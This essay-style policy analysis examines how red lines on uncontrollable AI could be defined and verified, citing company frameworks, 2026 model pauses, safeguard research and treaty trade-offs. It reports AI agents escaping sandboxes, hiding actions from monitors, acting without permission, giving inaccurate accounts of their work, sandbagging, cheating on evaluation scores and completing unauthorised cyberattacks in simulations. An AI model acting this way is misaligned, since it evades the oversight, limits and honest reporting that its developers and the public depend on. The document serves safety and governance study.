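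AI may handle long tasks less well in ordinary work than on benchmarks, which is another reason for caution. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. On OpenAI's own work, the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted. If military work is as messy as OpenAI's, states would give up less today by limiting long unsupervised runs than the benchmarks suggest.

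But wanting predictable agents is not always a reason to want more human supervision. The Department said it feared a model that would do too little. Developers reduce the opposite danger, that a model will do too much, partly by training models to stop when they reach a limit, and a commander in the middle of an operation may experience that as a refusal. The Department responded to the risk of refusal by removing the supplier, but kept seeking agents from other suppliers. The Council on Foreign Relations also describes a competing danger, that an army which underrates a new technology will give its enemies a decisive advantage.

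The contrary view is strongest for routine work in peacetime. An agent that loses track of its instructions handles logistics poorly, so training it to retain them makes it both safer and more useful. A monitor that occasionally pauses a supply agent causes some delay, but the army keeps most of the benefit.

The monitor is much less useful on an unmanned vessel whose communications an enemy has jammed. If it pauses the agent, nobody can inspect the session and tell the agent to continue. The navy must choose between a vessel that may stop during a battle and one that carries on without review.

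## Do red lines still forbid anything once they can be checked?

Suppose a treaty said that navies must not lose control of their unmanned vessels. A navy whose vessel was sailing alone with its communications jammed could claim that it still had control, and nobody could show otherwise until the vessel disobeyed. A rule that no vessel may act for more than an hour without contact would be much easier to check, because inspectors could watch a trial. But the navy wants a vessel that can work alone for longer, and the rule would forbid one even if it would have behaved perfectly.

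A ban on uncontrollable AI can draw its red line at an outcome or at a capability. Inspectors can check for the outcome only when it is too late, while banning the capability takes away something states want. How much a red line forbids therefore depends on its operational definition, which names an observable test so that two inspectors would reach the same verdict.

### One sentence and four ways to check it

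The red line on self-improvement that scientists drew at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing in 2024 shows how much the choice of test matters. It would prohibit any AI system "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes an AI that trains its own successor, but the scientists did not specify how much approval or assistance is enough. Inspectors could test for compliance in at least four ways.

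| Basis in the statement | Possible rule | What inspectors would measure |
|---|---|---|
| "explicit human approval" | A person approves each training run | Signed approvals, compared with the runs that took place |
| "and assistance" | People do a minimum share of the research | How people and AI divide the work |
| "able to" | No model passes a test of research ability | The model's score |
| The plan to register large training runs | Training stays under a limit on computing power | The number of operations used in training |

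The limit on computing power goes further than the scientists did, since they asked governments only to register large runs.

### Approval of each training run

A rule that a person must approve each training run would forbid very little of what leading developers do now. People at OpenAI still decide which models to scale up, and a company is unlikely to use months of computing power on a run that no manager has approved.

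The rule could matter more for small experiments. It would considerably slow a project like Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models if every small training run needed its own signature, but it would change almost nothing if one signature could cover the whole project.

The easiest way to comply in form only is to approve proposals without reading them. If agents propose 1,000 experiments a day and five people each spend eight hours reviewing them, each proposal gets 2.4 minutes. Reviewers will be tempted to spend even less if the proposals nearly always turn out to be sound.

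Critics of military AI raise the same objection. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. A commander's signature would then not show that the commander had made the decision.

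Inspectors could make approval harder to fake by secretly inserting flawed proposals and counting how many the reviewers reject, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. A developer would then need reviewers with enough time and knowledge to reject bad proposals, and approval would limit the pace of research instead of adding a few minutes to each run. The rule would also have to ensure that a person gave the approval, because in AISI's simulated attacks GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission.

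### A minimum share of human work

If a rule requires people to do part of the research, whether a laboratory complies could depend on what inspectors count. With a minimum human share of 50 per cent, Anthropic would fail if inspectors counted merged code, because Claude writes more than 80 per cent of it. It could pass if they counted who leads each task, because Claude leads only 26 per cent of the work.

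A developer could also meet the minimum by giving people unimportant work. If inspectors counted hours, the developer could hire staff to write reports that nobody used. A better measure would weight each task by how long it would take people without AI.

Under that measure, we can use Amdahl's law to estimate how much the rule would limit the speed of research. If people do a share *h* of the work at their old pace, the research cycle can run at most 1/*h* times as fast as before. A minimum human share of 50 per cent therefore caps the speed-up at 2 times, and a minimum of 20 per cent caps it at 5 times. A developer could raise the cap by hiring more researchers and dividing the human work among them, though some steps would be hard to divide.

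The sacrifice grows as AI improves. When AI works 3 times faster than people, a 20 per cent minimum reduces the speed of research from 3 times the old pace to about 2.1 times. When AI works 50 times faster, the same minimum reduces it from 50 times the old pace to about 4.6 times. A government might agree to such a rule while the sacrifice is small and want to withdraw a few years later.

### A test of research ability

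A capability test would apply whether or not anyone used the model to design a successor. Examiners would give the model research tasks, and the developer could not keep or use it if it scored above a set mark.

How much a red line forbids depends almost entirely on where its threshold is set. If the threshold were the ability to do a well-defined research task that takes a skilled person a few days, OpenAI's automated research intern would already be illegal. If it were the ability to develop a successor with no human help, no publicly known model would break the rule. Each state would prefer a threshold just above what its own best model can do.

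A developer could cheat by submitting a weakened version of its model, withholding useful tools or training the model to fail. A model may also underperform in tests even if its developer does not intend it to, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, deals with sandbagging by finding a test method that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. Treaty inspectors could do the same, but if they allowed generously for hidden ability, they would ban some models that have none.

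Whether a model is banned can also depend on the scoring rules. By METR's estimates, a 40-hour limit on time horizon would allow GPT-5.6 Sol if examiners counted cheating as failure and ban it if they counted cheating as success.

This rule could require giving up more than any of the other three. If the threshold were low, a developer would have to give up an entire general-purpose model, including its uses in medicine or logistics, because the same reasoning and coding skills serve many purposes.

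### A limit on computing power

Inspectors can estimate the computation used in training by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the proportion of that speed used and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform up to 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of capacity for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The calculation requires no judgement about what the model can do, so two inspectors with the same records should agree.

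A limit on the size of training runs is only loosely connected to self-improvement. An AI system could design its successor without human help and stay under the limit, while a run above it would be illegal even if people had planned every step. A limit below the size of today's largest runs would stop developers from repeating them, whether people or AI did the research. A higher limit would not block any runs until developers were able to exceed it.

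A developer could comply in form only by splitting a long training run into stages and reporting each as a separate run. It could also train a model on the outputs of a larger one, gaining some of the benefit of the computing power used for the larger model without counting it.

Better training methods would weaken the limit even if nobody cheated. If the computing power needed for a given performance halved every year, then after three years a training run at the limit would achieve what once required eight times as much computing power. AI that finds more efficient training methods would speed this up. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and those with the most chips would have the most to lose each time.

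### How OpenAI and Anthropic defined the line

AI companies have already written operational tests for self-improvement and tried to follow them. OpenAI's framework has two levels, one of which is "High". A model reaches it when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten its security.

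OpenAI uses "Critical" to mean fully automated AI research. A model counts as Critical if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. This pace must last for several months. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

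The speed test is fairly objective, but it detects the problem late. In OpenAI's example, a generation takes four weeks, so if "several months" means three, the company will have trained about three new generations by the time the evidence is complete. A test of the agent itself could give an earlier warning, but the definition doesn't set a score at which an agent counts as "superhuman".

Anthropic's earlier policy also had two thresholds. A model crossed the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It crossed the higher one if it could make "effective training compute", which is computing power adjusted for efficiency improvements, grow as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated the average growth at about 35 times a year, so the higher threshold was growth of 35², or roughly 1,000 times,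 in one year.

In effect, Anthropic set its higher line at twice the usual rate of progress and OpenAI set its line at five times. The companies used different measures and baselines, but the gap is still large for two attempts to define the same danger. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, which would be close to a twofold line and far from a fivefold one. METR was measuring performance on well-specified tasks, so its estimate does not settle whether either company had crossed its line.

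When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it judged the lower threshold partly by surveying its own staff. None of the 16 respondents thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Their views are relevant because people who use a model every day know its weaknesses. But they worked for the company whose plans depended on the answer, and a rival government would hardly accept their opinions as proof.

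Anthropic rewrote its policy in the same month and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is good evidence that a developer may abandon a commitment that would slow it down when its rivals have not made the same one, but weaker evidence against a treaty, which would bind the rivals too.

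### What happened when Astra reached OpenAI's cyber line

The most serious test of OpenAI's framework came with GPT-6 Astra, the model that later solved AISI's hardest cyber range. A model reaches the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

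On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all agents running on the model, even during training and testing.

OpenAI took until 1 September to conclude that Astra had crossed the line. The model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led trials, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

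These results are strong evidence of skill, but the definition requires success against "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to decide whether it had seen enough. It chose the cautious answer. Another inspector might have reached a different verdict because Astra solved none of the hardest challenges in Irregular's separate tests. A government that badly wanted to keep a model could use the same uncertainty to claim that the model had not crossed the line.

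Crossing the line did not end Astra's development. On the day it designated the model as Critical, OpenAI announced that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, and it began the release two days later. The framework allowed this because it requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and the company decides when they are adequate.

The line probably helped delay a large training run for future versions of Astra, which OpenAI held back until 28 August, when it had put new safety and security requirements in place. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards, so we cannot attribute the whole delay to the line.

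The line had a clearer effect on who could use the model and how. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders. The company warned that its safeguards could also interrupt legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring added about 20 per cent computing overhead.

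OpenAI therefore gave up time, computing power and convenience, but it kept the capability. An intelligence service in the same position would have given up even less, because it would presumably be among the users with full access.

The decision to release Astra depended on a judgement about its safeguards, which is no easier to check than the judgement about its capability. OpenAI placed decoy targets around the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. Yet in AISI's simulation, Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2 per cent of runs. The set-ups differed, and neither represents ordinary use. A treaty that allowed Critical models with adequate safeguards would have to specify which kind of test to use.

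By 18 August, less than two weeks after the warning, OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. It had good reason to learn from the summer's failures, but a red line is a weak restraint on a developer that can change it while crossing it. Under a treaty, other governments would have to agree to the change.

OpenAI's safety standards later had a stronger effect on another model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that its requirements slow releases and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet them. Even so, hacking ability kept advancing, as GPT-6.2 Astra's faster runs on AISI's hardest range showed.

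### One shared definition or several steps

CeSIA, a French AI safety centre that helped launch the Global Call, thinks companies' red lines are often weak or vague. It argues that without clear, measurable definitions, a company can reinterpret a line to allow its next, more powerful model. It wants researchers to combine the companies' thresholds into one framework, perhaps starting with OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for self-improvement. Campaigners could then point to a minimum that every major laboratory already supports.

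Shared definitions would make it harder to move a red line unnoticed. But if one company would stop at a twofold acceleration and another only at a fivefold one, the limit both already support is the fivefold one. Harmonising the thresholds this way would make the line clearer, but would also set it at the laxest level.

CeSIA also recognises that a line can be too strict. It thinks a ban on models as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, would probably have been a mistake. It therefore wants laws and treaties to include a way to update the technical tests as the science changes. Updates would help when better methods weaken a limit on computing power, but they would also give reluctant governments regular opportunities to loosen the rules.

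The Chinese security analyst Liu Chong argues for graded responses instead of one fixed threshold. For example, a developer might have to notify other governments once AI had made its research 1.5 times faster, let in outside evaluators at 2 times and pause at 5 times. Measurement errors would then do less damage, since a model mistakenly judged to have just crossed a line might bring an inspection rather than a ban. Governments could also start with the steps they find easiest to accept.

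The weakness of a graded system is that only the highest step takes the capability away, and that step still needs a definition. States might accept every duty to report but never agree on when to pause. OpenAI's framework is already graded, and even its highest level led mainly to stronger safeguards in Astra's case.

The United States and China plan a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but they have not yet agreed even on how serious an incident must be to require notification. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share.

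Chinese and American rules are not close to a shared line on self-improvement either. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 names recursive self-improvement as a risk, but it is only guidance, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. China's binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public, so they might not cover a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research. In the United States, Dario Amodei has proposed that independent evaluators work inside laboratories, with checkpoints that take effect when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities, but no law requires this.

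Around December 2026, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so a lower number means better prediction. Governments could raise the limits on capability as they gained confidence in safety methods.

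Perplexity is a single number, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories' scores are difficult to compare and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The company also left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

### The dispute over defining autonomous weapons

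Governments have spent more than a decade on a similar problem with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves. This definition includes some weapons without AI and excludes drones whose pilots choose the targets. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

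An inspector could find such a red line very difficult to apply. The same drone might require an operator's approval for every strike one day and, after a change of settings, attack by itself the next. A News notes that public information does not always show how involved people were in an attack. Even a complete record of approvals would not show whether the operator had time to think before giving them.

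Campaigners have proposed several narrower lines. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and weapons that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

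Inspectors could more easily check whether a weapon targets people than whether its operators have meaningful control over it. For example, they could examine the target descriptions in its software. But a ban on targeting people would deny armies a capability they may want. A ban on weapons without meaningful control seems to require giving up less, because every government can claim that its own weapons comply.

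A clearer definition would not have been enough to produce a treaty. Government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the Geneva conference in November 2026, but not on whether it should be legally binding. The conference works by consensus, so any one state can block a treaty, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

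The United States and China found it easier to agree on vaguer words. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two leaders wanted people to be involved in any military decision made with AI. They also agreed that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Without a definition of "major", each government can decide which of its own operations count.

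### Which readings bind, and whom

Approval of each training run is the only one of the four rules that could place almost no burden on leading developers today, provided that one signature covers many experiments and nobody tests the reviewers. In that form, it would also barely restrict automated research. It would start to constrain developers when they wanted to remove the last people from the research cycle, and the first developer to reach that point would give up the most. If inspectors tested the reviewers with flawed proposals, the rule could slow developers much sooner.

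Requiring humans to do a minimum share of the work would constrain laboratories that already rely heavily on AI, at least if inspectors measured that share by code or working time. The rule would be hardest on a state with many chips but few researchers, because a state with many researchers could divide the human work among them and lose less speed.

A capability test binds the leader first. IFP estimates that American models are about eight months ahead of Chinese ones. If a treaty banned any model better than America's best, American developers would have to stop at once, while Chinese developers could legally keep improving for about eight months, until the American lead was gone. China would give up only what it might have achieved after that.

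A limit on the size of each training run would also first restrict the developers with the largest computing clusters. But it would take away less of the American advantage in chips, because American companies could still carry out more runs at once and serve more users. To remove that advantage, a treaty would have to limit each country's total computing power, which would also restrict hospitals, banks and other businesses not involved in AI research.

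## Can states keep the capability and ban only the loss of control?

Supporters of a ban can avoid choosing between a rule that barely restricts anyone and one that takes away useful AI. A treaty could keep the capability legal but forbid states to use it without adequate safeguards, much as aviation law allows airliners but bars uncertified ones from flying.

### How safeguards could offset capability

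An AI system that is able to escape will do so only if it also has a tendency to try and its safeguards fail. Suppose a model tries to break out in 1 of every 1,000 runs, its safeguards miss 10 per cent of the attempts, and 20 per cent of the missed attempts succeed. The model then escapes in 2 of every 100,000 runs.

A more skilled model might succeed in 80 per cent of the attempts that its safeguards miss, which would raise the figure to 8. But if the developer also halved both the model's rate of attempts and the share that the safeguards miss, the figure would return to 2, and the state would have a stronger model at no greater risk per run.

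This works only if the developer can change each factor separately. A model that is better at hacking may also be better at getting past its safeguards. If the safeguards missed 40 per cent of its escape attempts, it would escape in 16 of every 100,000 runs, even after the developer had halved its tendency to try.

Stix and colleagues focus on conditions outside the model because researchers understand too little about how capabilities and dispositions lead to loss of control. An operator can decide where to use a system, what tools it has and what it may do with them. For example, an army could let an AI supply agent read the stock database but not alter it, and require an officer's approval for large orders. Inspectors could check these permissions more easily than a model's dispositions, but the army could change the permissions after the inspectors left.

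In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI calls for amending SB 53, California's law on frontier models, to require developers to monitor these models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. This safeguard would make training more expensive without making any capability illegal.

### Would states build safeguards anyway?

Supporters add that states want control for their own reasons, since a weapon that disobeys is a poor weapon. Commanders do want agents that usually obey, but states have less reason to pay to prevent a rare disaster, because part of the benefit goes to other countries.

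In the earlier two-state example, each state loses 100 if either causes an accident. Suppose a safeguard costs 1.5 and lowers the chance that a state's own systems cause an accident by one percentage point. This cuts that state's expected losses by about 1, so installing the safeguard alone leaves it about 0.5 worse off. But the safeguard also cuts the rival's expected losses by about 1. If both states install it, each pays 1.5 and avoids about 2 in expected losses.

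Self-interest would therefore produce some safeguards, but fewer than both states would like. A treaty that required more could benefit both states and let them keep the capability, but each would be tempted to save the 1.5 by leaving the added safeguards to its rival.

### What developers gave up in 2026

AI companies have already stopped using some systems they could not trust. Most of the known cases are from OpenAI, which acted after its agents broke into other organisations' systems or got past restrictions. Two of these cases involved reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a score.

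| What OpenAI stopped | How long | What carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Smaller-scale training and evaluations |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools | 11 days, until 1 October | Tests of its own defences |
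| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in late September | Work on the underlying model |

Anthropic also halted external cyber tests that summer and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) shows that the August pause was partial. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had also stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited and more secure way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. It moved safety research into the new environments first.

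The company reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total for either. If chips were the only limit on research and all of it needed the new monitoring, the 20 per cent overhead would make a year's work take more than 14 months.

The September pause began after a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company's August rules told staff to pause the activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert had top priority, they missed that deadline by about two hours.

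Before it resumed training, OpenAI used agents' hacking skill to improve its safeguards. It set teams of agents to attack its defences, and they found unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape their isolated environments and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and says it found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

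Outsiders could not confirm that the repairs were enough. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, reported in October that an earlier pilot review had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

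The August and September pauses lasted 25 days in total. If every American developer had stopped completely for that long while Chinese developers carried on, the eight-month American lead that IFP estimates would have shrunk by about a tenth, which a state could probably accept. OpenAI did not wait for outsiders to verify every repair, and a halt that lasted until they had done so might be much longer.

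Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that in August OpenAI may have become the first leading laboratory to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

### Two models that changed in opposite directions

GPT-6 Astra is some of the best evidence that a developer can improve capability and behaviour together. It was much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI found it was also much more likely to respect explicit restrictions. In one test, Astra never tried to get round an automated reviewer that had refused to let it take an action. It also refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited cyber requests that testers had disguised, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

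OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse in this respect. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less likely to give up on a difficult task, but sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also gave less accurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

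The results for the two models suggest that the link between capability and disobedience is not fixed, but also that developers do not yet control it reliably, since OpenAI still had to investigate why GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse. GPT-6 Astra's good results came from OpenAI's own tests, but in AISI's simulation the model completed more unauthorised attacks than its predecessor.

### Can developers make models safer without weakening them?

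If states can keep the capability and ban only the loss of control, they would give up little power by accepting a rule on safeguards. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find training methods to mitigate ten faults that existing tests can measure, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests.

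For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. For example, a method that raised a model's result from 60 to 80 out of 100 achieved half the possible improvement. The researchers combined three to five tests for each fault using a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve the result on any one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly lowered the model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

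For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had not seen. Methods the researchers tried on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size, still worked.

The researchers then compared the agents with 28 people experienced in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

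Developers bound by a treaty would often need an older model's help to make a new one safe. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual safety training. They scored the early version's behaviour in simulations designed to provoke all ten faults. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

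These experiments suggest that developers can reduce known faults without an obvious loss of ability. But the main tests of ability did not cover hacking or long tasks, two things states want from agents. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer might use to make a model more capable.

The method also depends on quick feedback. An agent that trains a model in half an hour can try many ideas in a day. If a fault appears only during a three-day task, the agent can run only ten trials a month when it runs them one after another. Chen and colleagues worry that safety may therefore improve more slowly than capability. In a race, a state could finish a stronger model long before it finished testing the safeguards.

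The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score by chance, but in some they tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. However, the researchers also used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for cheating, so the monitor may have shared the agents' blind spots.

Some researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, want to avoid these problems by building highly capable systems that are not agents. Such a system would answer questions and estimate how likely each answer is to be true, but would not pursue goals in the world. A state could use it to design a vaccine or interpret satellite images, but could not have it run a network operation on its own or command a vessel that was out of contact. The restriction would also be easy to undo, because anyone with the model could build it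 into an agent.

### What war might change

Safeguards take time to build and test, and a government at war may not wait for them. Suppose a state rates the harm from defeat at 50 and the harm from an AI accident at 100, and that using an untested system raises the chance of an accident by two percentage points. The added accident risk raises expected harm by 2. In peacetime, the system might lower the chance of defeat from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which reduces expected harm by only 0.25, so the state waits. In a war, it might lower the chance from 40 to 30 per cent, which reduces expected harm by 5, so the state goes ahead.

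In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) study civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that are not between great powers. They hypothesize that these conflicts raise the chance of a great-power war, as well as the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism and from loss of control of AI.

They find the strongest evidence for the link to great-power war. Smaller wars have drawn in great powers before, and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. The evidence on terrorism is more mixed. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, but so far armed groups have learned human skills from war zones, not how to use advanced AI.

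Kempkey and colleagues call the hypothesis about loss of control the most speculative, and do not try to estimate the risk. They think a government under pressure might deploy a system before making it safe, or give it more authority because there are too few officials and soldiers. Fighting could also make it harder to notice a failure, trace it to a particular system, and reach the machines to shut them down.

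There is little direct evidence for any of this. Pete Hegseth's order to put speed ahead of perfect alignment lends some support to the idea that states face pressure to deploy AI, since the United States was not even fighting another great power when he gave it.

Kempkey and colleagues also explain why war could make governments more careful. An unpredictable system can cause a military disaster, so commanders may prefer one they know to be reliable, and good safeguards may not reduce performance much. Their argument about loss of control depends on smaller states and armed groups obtaining highly capable AI. But the United States and China already have it, so in a war between them the pressure to neglect safety could begin at once.

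### Can anyone prove that a system is under control?

A treaty on safeguards would have to specify how good they must be, but nobody can yet certify that a highly capable system will stay under control. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that software meets an exact specification. But *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes the methods for doing this as severely underdeveloped and inadequate for language models and complex agents.

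Inspectors could instead run a system many times and count the failures. If it never fails in *n* independent runs, they can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 runs without a failure. A developer that ran 30,000 agents a day could still see a failure every three or four days if the true rate was close to that limit.

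The calculation also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in real use, but a model that can recognise a test might behave differently. Stix and colleagues point out that a system could malfunction even if researchers had solved the problem of giving it the right goals. They recommend constant monitoring, emergency plans and limits on what a system can affect.

A rule that demanded proof would therefore ban today's most capable agents until somebody found a way to provide it. States could keep the agents if the rule accepted good test results instead, but they would still run some risk of losing control of them.

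### Could rivals work on safeguards together?

States have shared safeguards with rivals before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries benefited from preventing accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets.

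Some AI safeguards are harder to share because they also improve the system. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it both better behaved and more useful. If a weapon is less effective when it disobeys, a state that helps a rival control AI weapons also makes those weapons more effective.

Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers in working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival specifically, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by planting hidden weaknesses in a shared system. Given these dangers, they judge that cooperation is less difficult in research on verification and shared protocols than in infrastructure and evaluations.

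Verification methods mostly check what a developer has already claimed, such as how much computing power a training run used, so research on them need not make models stronger. Inspectors might still learn about a data centre's chips and security, and a partner could build a way to fake compliance into the methods. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods openly and paying people who find flaws.

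Protocols, such as a shared definition of an AI incident, reveal few secrets because they largely consist of common knowledge. However, governments may push for standards that favour their own companies.

Sharing infrastructure is riskier because a rival could use the chips or research software to build stronger models. Evaluations can involve state secrets. For instance, a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon might reveal what the test's designers know about such weapons. Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out cooperation in either area.

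Their ranking suggests that rivals could work together on checking safeguards while each developed its own. That would be less helpful to a state that did not know how to make its models safe, but public research can provide some of the missing help. Chen and colleagues, for example, have published their code, so developers in any country can use it.

### What the rule would cost the leader and the follower

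Suppose a treaty forbids states from using a new AI capability until they prove that their safeguards work. The leading state reaches the capability in month 0 and its rival in month 8, in line with IFP's estimate of the American lead. This table uses invented figures for how long the safeguards take.

| Situation | Leader can use it from | Follower can use it from | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
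| No rule | Month 0 | Month 8 | 8 months |
| Each state needs 6 months to develop its own safeguards | Month 6 | Month 14 | 8 months |
| Leader needs 6 months, and the follower copies its safeguards in 2 | Month 6 | Month 10 | 4 months |
| Leader needs 12 months, then both can use its safeguards at once | Month 12 | Month 12 | None |

The leader gives up most when its safeguards are slow to develop and easy to copy. It therefore has a reason to keep them secret, even though publishing them would make an accident in the rival state less likely. It could shorten the delay by starting work on safeguards before it reached the capability and by having a large supply of chips. If nobody could prove that any safeguards worked, the leader would have to wait indefinitely while its rival caught up.

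The ban would be harder on the follower in some ways. If the follower had a tenth of the leader's computing power, the 300,000 test runs would use ten times as large a share of it. The follower would also lose the chance to catch up by skipping safeguards. If the leader spent six months on safeguards and the follower skipped them, the follower could start using the capability in month 8, only two months after the leader.

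## Would rival powers accept a ban that has a price?

A state that leads in AI could lose months of its advantage under a rule on safeguards, and more under a ban on the capability itself. It might still agree if it thought an unlimited race would be worse. Whether the United States and China could both think so depends on what they believe winning would bring, and on how far each could trust the other or verify its compliance.

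### When the prize makes the race too dangerous

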